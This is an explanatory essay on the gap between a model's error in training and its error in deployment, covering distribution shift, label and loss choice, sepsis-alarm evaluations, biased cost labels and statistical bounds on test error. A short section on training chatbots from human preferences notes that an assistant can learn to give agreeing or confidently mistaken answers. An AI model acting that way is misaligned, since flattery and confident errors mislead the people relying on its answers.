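# Why low risk in training does not guarantee low risk in deployment

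## Training risk, deployment risk and the assumption that links them

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples. Someone collects past cases with their correct answers, such as e-mails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A computer then searches a large family of possible rules for one that reproduces those answers with few mistakes. This rule is the model, which people then apply to new cases whose answers are not yet known.

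Developers normally publish a model's error rate, which they measure on data much like the data they fitted the model to. That rate may not hold on other data. Amos Storkey opens *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection from Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, with ordinary examples. A camera company wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras. A consultancy sells software for detecting network intrusions that it developed on data from four years ago. Even if both products tested very well, they might not work on the new camera or against this year's intruders.

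### Loss, risk and empirical risk

Let $x$ be the input (the text of an e-mail), $y$ the outcome (spam or legitimate) and $f$ the model, so that $f(x)$ is its prediction. The **loss** $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad one prediction is, given the actual outcome. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, people often use the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

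The **training environment** $P$ is the population and process that the training data came from. The **risk** of a model in $P$ is its expected loss over that population:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is simply the share of cases in the population that the model gets wrong. A risk in this sense always belongs to some environment, and the same model can have a risk of 2% in one and 20% in another. (The word has a different meaning in law. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.)

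Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ directly, because nobody has the whole population. What the builder does have is a sample of $n$ cases, and the average loss on those is the **empirical risk**:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

**Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) means choosing the rule with the smallest $\hat R_n$ from the family under consideration. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presents it as a principle of induction. The builder minimises $\hat R_n$ because the expected loss cannot be computed, and expects the chosen rule's expected loss to be close to the lowest possible.

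Suppose a spam filter must use one of three rules, and the only data are ten of one person's e-mails, four of them spam. Flagging every message that contains a link catches all the spam but also three legitimate messages, for an empirical risk of 0.3. Flagging every message from an unknown sender misses one piece of spam and makes no other mistake, for 0.1. Flagging nothing gives 0.4. ERM therefore selects the unknown-sender rule, but its risk over all the mail this person receives could easily be 0.2 or 0.3, because ten messages are a small sample. Modern systems apply the same method on a much larger scale, adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings a little at a time to reduce the average loss.

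Some error would remain even if the builder knew $P$ completely. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best possible rule is wrong for 40% of them.

### The assumption of one distribution

The standard theory assumes that the training cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution $P$, and that the cases the model meets later are further draws from the same $P$. *Independent* means that the result of one draw does not affect the next. Under this assumption, the average loss over a large training sample will be close to the average loss over future cases.

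The theory otherwise requires little. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, $P$ can be any distribution, and the labels may contain mistakes. They consider the assumption safe enough for handwritten digits from a large number of writers, but say it fails badly in drug discovery. Laboratory tests there are expensive, so chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, and the tested compounds do not represent the rest. The standard theory also assumes that $P$ does not change over time.

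Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the assumption a contract that deployment often breaks. CS 182's *Lecture 16* (2022), from a university course on deep learning, calls it "the big lie of machine learning", a phrase it credits to the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, and notes that almost all supervised learning methods rely on it. The assumption is often close enough to true to be useful, but nothing in the training data shows when it has stopped being so.

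### Deployment risk as a sum of three parts

Call the population and process that the model meets in use the **deployment environment**, $Q$. The number that matters to anyone affected by the model is $R_Q(f)$, its risk there. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$R_Q(f) \;=\; \hat R_n(f) \;+\; \big[R_P(f)-\hat R_n(f)\big] \;+\; \big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big]$$

This identity holds for any $P$ and $Q$. The first term, the empirical risk, is known exactly. The second is the gap between risk on the sample and risk on the population it was drawn from. The third is the gap between risk on that population and risk on the population in which people use the model.

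The gap between sample and population is the subject of classical learning theory. Part of it is ordinary sampling luck. Part of it is a bias that ERM itself creates, because a search through many rules for the lowest score will tend to favour rules that happened to be lucky on this sample. Vapnik gives a bound that covers every rule in the family at once. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the true error rate exceeds the empirical one by less than

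$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1)-\ln\eta}{n}}$$

where $h$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of rules is. For rules that draw a straight boundary through ten input variables, $h$ is 11. At 95% confidence the bound is then about 27 percentage points with 1,000 training cases and 3.5 points with 100,000. For large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be of much use, and practitioners rely on a **held-out test** instead: they set aside some data from $P$, keep it out of the fitting, and measure the error on it. If a model errs on 5% of 2,000 held-out cases, its risk in $P$ is very probably within a point or so of 5%.

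More data from $P$ therefore shrinks the gap between sample and population, and enough data can make it negligible. The gap between $P$ and $Q$, however, is a difference between two population averages, so for a given model it does not depend on the sample size $n$. Refitting on a larger sample from $P$ changes the model and may widen or narrow this gap, but the gap need not approach zero as $n$ grows. A larger held-out test does not help either, since the held-out cases also come from $P$.

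Opinion surveys have the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. One used a non-probability sample with a median size of 25,000, and the other was a designed survey with a median sample of 2,700. Compared with national vaccination records, the large survey was off by 37% on average and the small one by 14%. The large survey also had narrower confidence intervals, so its less accurate estimates looked more precise. Both surveys estimated a single percentage and did not make predictions about individuals, but in either task a large sample from the wrong population gives a precise answer about that population rather than the intended one.

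The gap between the risks under $P$ and $Q$ can be negative, as when a hospital with unusually difficult patients develops a model that a hospital with easier patients then uses. What we can prove about the gap's size depends on how we assume $P$ and $Q$ are related.

### Kinds of shift

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is a **distribution shift**. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution stays the same.

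In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, $P(Y\mid X)$, does not. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but (passive smoking aside) the danger to someone with given habits stays the same. A model that predicts this danger correctly for every level of smoking will therefore still be correct after the ban. Most models, however, are only approximately correct, and mainly for inputs that were common in training.

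Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If 5% of the test images were taken at night, the measured risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. In a delivery fleet that does half its driving after dark, the same detector has a risk of 11%, even though its error rates on day and night images have not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions the extreme case of a vision model trained only on daytime images and deployed at night. Its builders would have no measurement of its error rate at night.

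Under **label shift**, the frequency of outcomes changes, but cases with a given outcome look as they did before. $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ does not. For example, influenza is far more common in January than in July, but it causes much the same fever and cough in both months. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

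**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The chapter's example is that the right name for a soft drink depends on which region of the United States the speaker is in. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles also change over time. Because the inputs can look unchanged, concept shift is hard to notice without recent outcomes to compare against.

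Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradicted others, including one under which $P(Y\mid X)$ does change. They also set aside shifts that combine several kinds, because they considered these rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. More recently, *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate or pure label shift is not enough for common tasks, and develops a model that covers both.

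D2L describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup compared patients' blood with blood from university students. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Such cues, which work in training but fail elsewhere, are known as shortcuts. D2L calls this extreme covariate shift, but that seems too generous. Practically everyone in the startup's data with an older man's blood was ill, while many of the older men tested in practice would be healthy. The probability of disease given the blood sample therefore differs between the two environments, whereas covariate shift assumes it stays the same. According to Zhao, the most common mistake in the area is to name the shift without checking that the part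 assumed to be stable really is.

The model can also change $Q$. D2L describes a hypothetical lender whose data associate Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts approving loans based on footwear, applicants buy Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

### A test that gets better and worse at once

Label shift can ruin a model for its purpose while its error rate improves. Consider a test with a sensitivity of 90% (it gives an alarm for 90% of people who have the condition) and a specificity of 95% (it stays silent for 95% of those who do not). Its developer measures it in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the condition. A screening programme then uses it on a population where the prevalence is 1%. For 10,000 people in each place:

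| | Clinic (10%) | Screening (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| Overall error rate | 550 / 10,000 = 5.5% | 505 / 10,000 = 5.05% |

The share of alarms that are correct is the **positive predictive value** (PPV). With prevalence $\pi$,

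$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

Two in three alarms are real in the clinic, but only about one in seven is real in the screening programme, so the people who follow up alarms there will spend most of their time on healthy patients. Yet the gap between risk in $P$ and risk in $Q$ is slightly negative, because the test errs less often on healthy people and they make up more of the screening population. As Eisenberg points out, overall accuracy always lies between the sensitivity and the specificity, so the error rate in this example stays between 5% and 10% at any prevalence. A useless test that never gave an alarm would have an error rate of only 1% in the screening programme.

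Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, point out that a doctor with a positive test result needs the probability that it is correct, which sensitivity and specificity do not give. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* applies the formula to hospital scores that warn of a patient's decline. At a prevalence of 2%, only about a third of alarms are correct, even with 99% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The C-statistic, also called AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, it does not depend on how common positives are, and pure label shift leaves it unchanged.

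In practice, a change of setting rarely alters prevalence alone. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* acknowledges that sensitivity and specificity can vary with prevalence. Patients in a specialist clinic may well be sicker and easier to detect than those a screening programme finds, in which case the true PPV in screening would be below 15%.

### Developers, deployers and users

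The **developer** builds the model and supplies it. EU law calls this party the provider. The **deployer** is the organisation that puts the model to use in its own setting, and the **user** is the person who acts on the output. With a hospital alarm, these might be a software company, the hospital and a nurse. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a bank builds its own credit model. The AI Act defines providers, deployers and the "intended purpose", which the provider specifies along with the context and conditions of use. This specification is the provider's description of $Q$.

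These parties usually have different information. The developer has the training data and can calculate the risk in $P$. The deployer has access to the patients, drivers or applicants who make up $Q$, but often lacks a record of the correct answers needed to calculate the risk. The nurse sees one alarm at a time and may be the first to suspect that most are false.

Those responsible for the model must decide whether a low error in $P$ justifies using it in $Q$, and a regulator, a court or a hospital board may later have to judge that decision. A held-out test can measure the risk in $P$. To justify using the model in $Q$, they also need some reason to believe that $Q$ resembles $P$ in the respects that matter, or a measurement from $Q$ itself.

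## Turning a practical goal into an error to minimise

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm wants fewer patients to die of sepsis, the organ damage that can follow an infection. A training program cannot minimise deaths directly, so someone first has to choose which decision the model will help with, which patients it will cover, which recorded outcome it will predict and how often, how much each mistake counts, and what score sets off an alarm. These choices fix the meaning of $x$, $y$ and $\ell$, and therefore of the risk. If the choices are bad, a model can have a low risk in both $P$ and $Q$ and still be useless or harmful.

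For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. The data scientists generally started with the data they had and tried one formulation after another until something seemed good enough. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance (one required an AUROC of 0.7) but were flexible about whether the outcome measured what they cared about. The researchers think this is probably because performance comes as a single number, while judging an outcome's validity takes several kinds of evidence.

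### The decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a rain dance with an umbrella. A policymaker who is considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter who is considering an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. If $a$ is the action, $Y$ the outcome and $u(a,Y)$ the payoff, the value of a little more $a$ is

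$$\frac{du}{da}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}}_{\text{requires predicting }Y}+\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial u}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}}_{\text{requires the effect of }a\text{ on }Y}$$

A model fitted to past cases helps estimate the first term, but it does not estimate $\partial Y/\partial a$, the effect of the action on the outcome. That effect is zero for carrying an umbrella, which does not change whether it rains, but it is the reason for treating sepsis.

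Ignoring the second term can do harm that does not show up in accuracy figures. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with good predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

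In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours, and 80% of them survive six months, treated or not. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. While the centre treats everyone, the model's AUROC is 0.66. After it stops treating fast tumours, the AUROC rises to 0.75, because the patients with poor predictions now die more often. A useful model's score can also fall, because a warning counts as a false alarm if doctors act on it and prevent a heart attack. To find out whether a model helps, the hospital has to compare how patients fare under the old and new treatment rules.

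Even a correct prediction may not identify the people whom an intervention would help. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a student may be very likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city. Extra tutoring would not change that. Sometimes money spent on improving predictions would do more good elsewhere. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving the model with expanding the capacity to screen people, and finds that prediction is not always the most important part of a programme that targets help.

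### The population

The developer also has to decide whose errors to average. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues was building a model to flag general-clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results well, but the patients with test results were those who already looked ill to a doctor, and the data scientist eventually dropped the project. Similarly, a lender learns whether people repay only if it gave them a loan, and an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired.

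Adding easy cases to the population can make the same model look better. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis model from the medical-records company Epic at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The test covered 198,494 hospital visits between March and August 2024, and clinicians did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Ranking people with minor injuries below people with sepsis is easy, but it doesn't much help a nurse on a ward.

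### The unit of prediction

Epic's model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so an evaluator can count one result per patient or one per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system around Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

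The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. For each hour of a stay, the prediction-level analysis compared the highest score of the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alarms that are correct (PPV) | 14.5% | 4% |
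| False alarms for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method answers a different question and is also biased upwards. If a patient has a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method discards the false alarm. Patients without sepsis also had little time to have false alarms, because they stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. The evaluator must also know who later became ill to pick the right eight hours, and no clinician knows that when an alarm sounds.

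The prediction-level result also depends on choices such as the eight-hour horizon. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller drop with the same horizon, from 0.89 per visit to 0.84 per prediction. They had retrained the model on local patients, while Tufts used the general version. The Tufts figure is also an average of separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so some of the difference may come from the calculation method.

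Hospitals often let staff mute an alarm that seems false. When the Tufts researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alarms, and that muting after these also silences later alarms that would have been correct.

### The label

The **label** is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It often stands in for an outcome that nobody recorded. For example, courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their data include only arrests.

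A well-documented case of a bad substitute comes from American healthcare. Health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, companies apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) linked one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 to their health records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

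At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict the next year's medical costs, and did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to discrimination and to barriers such as transport, work and distrust of doctors. The algorithm therefore predicted spending accurately but underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold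 with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
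|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform reasonably by the usual measures. A developer who compared them only on how well they predicted cost would have picked the first. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a condition is recorded only after someone diagnoses it. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

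Experts can also disagree about what the outcome is. Dutta and colleagues scored the same sepsis predictions against three official definitions. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had also used to train the model. SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting in the United States, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is used for public-health surveillance.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
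|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these AUROCs. Which definition gives the best score also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many patients meet it. An alarm raises the probability of sepsis from its base rate nearly sixfold under SEP-1, fourfold under Sepsis-3 and threefold under ASE.

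Some developers change the label because the first one is hard to predict. A data scientist told Guerdan and colleagues about a project on complications of diabetes that began by trying to predict heart disease. When this proved difficult, the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to biomarkers the model already used as inputs. The score improved, partly because the model was now predicting something close to its inputs. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about this overlap if the model were being used in a clinic.

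### The loss

Even when the error rate is the right target, training usually minimises something else. Suppose a model gives a septic patient a 30% probability of sepsis and predicts "no sepsis" because this is below 50%. If a small adjustment raises the probability to 31%, the prediction is still wrong and the error rate does not change. Nearly all small adjustments leave the error rate unchanged, so a program that learns by making them cannot use the error rate to find improvements.

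The usual substitute is the **log loss**, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. Raising $p$ from 30% to 31% reduces the log loss from 1.20 to 1.17, so the program can detect the improvement. The average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, which makes it a sensible substitute. But it can rank models differently from the error rate. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 51% in each of 100 cases makes no errors and has an average log loss of 0.67. Another model that gives the correct answer 99% in 98 cases and 40% in the other two makes two errors, but has an average log loss of only 0.03.

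Builders often add a penalty for complexity as well. Kleinberg and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda R(f)$$

The penalty $R(f)$, which is not the risk, is larger for rules that can fit the noise in a particular sample. The builder chooses its weight $\lambda$ by testing several values on data left out of the fitting. This improves predictions for new cases from the same distribution, which is what the builder set out to do.

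Optimising for a standard measure can also have unintended effects. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had built an essay grader with a six-point scale and optimised it for a popular measure of agreement with human graders. The grader almost never gave a six, and some students rewrote their essays as many as 60 times trying to get one. The team switched to another measure.

In medicine, the error rate's most serious defect is that it counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. A model catches 240 of the cases and raises 1,000 false alarms.

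| | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 300 | 0 | 3% | 300 × 20 = 6,000 |
| Use the model | 60 | 1,000 | 10.6% | 60 × 20 + 1,000 = 2,200 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 9,700 | 97% | 9,700 |

Choosing by error rate would mean flagging nobody, which would do nearly three times as much harm as using the model. The figure of 20 does not have to be exact, because the model does the least harm of the three options as long as a miss is between about 4 and 145 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation assumes that each catch prevents all the harm of a miss, which is true only if the staff would otherwise have overlooked the patient and the treatment works.

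### The alarm threshold

If a model's probabilities are accurate, the losses assigned to misses and false alarms determine when it should sound an alarm. Suppose a missed case of sepsis counts as a loss of 20 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If the probability of sepsis is $p$, the expected loss is $20p$ without an alarm and $1-p$ with one. The model should therefore sound an alarm when $20p > 1-p$, or when $p$ is above 1/21, about 4.8%. The common default threshold of 50% is correct only if a miss and a false alarm count as equal losses.

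Many scores are not probabilities, however. Epic's runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Hospitals therefore have to choose a threshold by counting the misses and false alarms that each one produces. A popular shortcut is to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Hospitals can do this without discussing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they are then implicitly treating it as $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. This ratio is 33 at a prevalence of 2.9% and 9 at 10%, although a missed case is no less serious on a ward where sepsis is common.

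Dutta and colleagues report balanced thresholds of this kind. For all visits, a threshold score of 9 caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and flagged 21.2% of visits. About one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis. For patients admitted from the emergency department, a threshold of 18 caught 69.4% of cases and flagged 35.7% of visits, of which about one in five involved sepsis. Whether nurses can check more than a third of these admissions depends on staffing, which neither the AUROC nor the threshold formula measures.

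A threshold can also become wrong when a tool is used in a new place. Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a score that informs decisions about jailing defendants before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data. According to Wang and colleagues, courts there detain too many people as a result.

### A helpful assistant as a training target

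The developer of a chatbot wants a helpful assistant, but helpfulness is harder to define than sepsis. Training usually begins with a different task, in which the model learns to predict the next token (which may be a whole word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text, with log loss as the error to minimise. Such a model can continue a text as its author might have, whether or not the author was helpful.

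People then compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the **reward model**, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether the code passes its tests.

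Like medical cost, a person's preference between two answers is a label. People usually prefer the more helpful answer, but they may prefer one that agrees with them or a confident one with a mistake they did not notice. An assistant trained on these preferences learns to produce such answers.

### The dispute over using predictions for decisions

Wang and colleagues argue that much of this cannot be repaired. They studied what they call predictive optimisation, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to decide about that person. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight with serious consequences, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. In each of the eight, they found some evidence of all seven flaws on their list, which include poor labels, confusing prediction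 with intervention, people gaming the score and no real way to contest a decision. They acknowledge that much of the evidence is partial or circumstantial, and they chose the eight for their importance rather than at random. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that the developer should have to justify using one.

The argument in favour starts from the many decisions that already depend on someone's guess about the future. The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues is hip and knee replacement, which takes months to recover from and is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, on 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010. They fitted a model to two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after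 surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. If surgeons had operated on eligible patients with ordinary risk instead of this group, they would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare and freed $158 million for patients who would benefit. They would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues reply that nearly four people would lose an operation for each futile one avoided. They also object that the model predicts death rather than benefit, and that patients differ in how much they value the surgery and what risks they would accept. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about benefit, finding that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. Like the 10.6% error rate in the sepsis example, the four-to-one ratio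 is not enough to decide whether the model should be used. The decision also depends on how bad a postponement is compared with a painful operation in the last months of life, and the patients have a better claim to make that comparison than the model's builders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their objection is weaker if the model is used only to redirect the riskiest 1% of operations.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that using algorithmic predictions in bail decisions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan calculate in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024) that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education would produce large benefits at no net cost to the government. They see this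 as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for expanding the programmes. Critics of bail algorithms reply that reminding defendants of their court dates also reduces missed appearances, and that a court looking only for the right people to detain may never try it.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The four critics later wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) with a much larger group of researchers. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the surgery paper, also co-wrote the study of health costs. The health systems in that study had assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, which turned a question about the effect of care into a prediction problem. The critics cite the resulting bias as evidence against predictive optimisation in general, while Obermeyer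 and colleagues conclude that biased labels can be fixed. The 84% reduction supports their conclusion. But the algorithm was already in use across the country when outside researchers, who had unusual access to both scores and health records, found the bias. This is a good reason to require developers to justify their label before anyone uses the model.

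## What can be proved about error in a new environment

Suppose a developer has chosen a sensible label and loss and has a finished model $f$. With labelled cases from the training environment $P$, the developer can prove quite a lot about $R_P(f)$ while assuming little, but proving anything about $R_Q(f)$ from the same cases takes further assumptions. This section uses the 0-or-1 loss, so risk is an error rate.

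### What a held-out test proves

If the held-out cases are independent draws from $P$ and played no part in building the model, the measured error $\hat R(f)$ is an average of $n$ independent results, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R_P(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. With 10,000 cases this is 0.0136, so in at least 95% of such tests the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of $R_P(f)$. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to both a one-line rule and a neural network with billions of parameters.

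Because the inequality holds for every possible error rate, its margin is wider than necessary when the error rate is low. If the measured error is 2%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points.

The calculation is simpler for failures that never occurred in the test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. By the **rule of three**, this chance drops below 5% once $p$ is larger than about $3/n$. A model that never failed in 10,000 cases could still fail in 3 out of 10,000, or 300 times a day in a service that handles a million cases daily. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, the developer needs about three million cases without a failure.

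### Leakage and repeated use of a test set

Information about the test cases can leak into training. Suppose half the X-rays in a test set belong to patients who have other X-rays in the training data, and the model has learned to recognise these patients. If it is wrong on 1% of their X-rays and 15% of those from new patients, the measured error is 8%. Collecting more X-rays in the same way would make the 8% estimate more precise, but the error on new patients would still be 15%.

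Developers can also spoil a test set by using it to choose between models. As in fitting, the search favours models that were lucky on these particular cases. The chance that at least one of $m$ measurements goes badly wrong is at most $m$ times the chance for a single one. This leads to a bound given by Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, no model on a list of $m$ has a true error that exceeds its measured error by more than

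$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 cases, choosing from 100 models increases the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points. Choosing from a million models increases it to 3.0 points, so even a very long list adds little to the margin.

However, the developer must write the list before looking at any results. In practice, developers often test a model, see whether it beat the previous best, and use that result to design the next one. After 100 rounds they have tested only 100 models, but different results would have led them to different models, and the bound has to cover every model they might have reached. With a yes-or-no answer in each round, there can be about $2^{100}$ of these, which raises the margin to 6.0 points. Testing the final model once on fresh cases brings the margin back to 1.4 points.

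The same problem arises when a hospital uses one set of data to choose an alarm threshold. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study a rule that goes down a list of thresholds and takes the first whose average loss, after a small correction, is below a target. The loss may rise and fall along the list, as it can when a threshold trades misses against false alarms. If the last threshold is truly safe, the expected loss with 100 thresholds can exceed the target by at most 1.8 percentage points with 10,000 cases, and by at most 5.6 points with 1,000. A hospital with 1,000 cases that aims for a loss of 10% could therefore end up near 16%. Aldirawi, Li and Guo also show that for this rule, with $m$ thresholds and $n$ cases, an excess of order $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ is sometimes unavoidable.

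The argument uses an artificial example in which the losses at different thresholds are independent. Suppose 100 thresholds each have a true loss rate of 15%, the target is 10%, and there are 100 cases. Each threshold has about a 5.5% chance of showing a loss rate below 10% by luck, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

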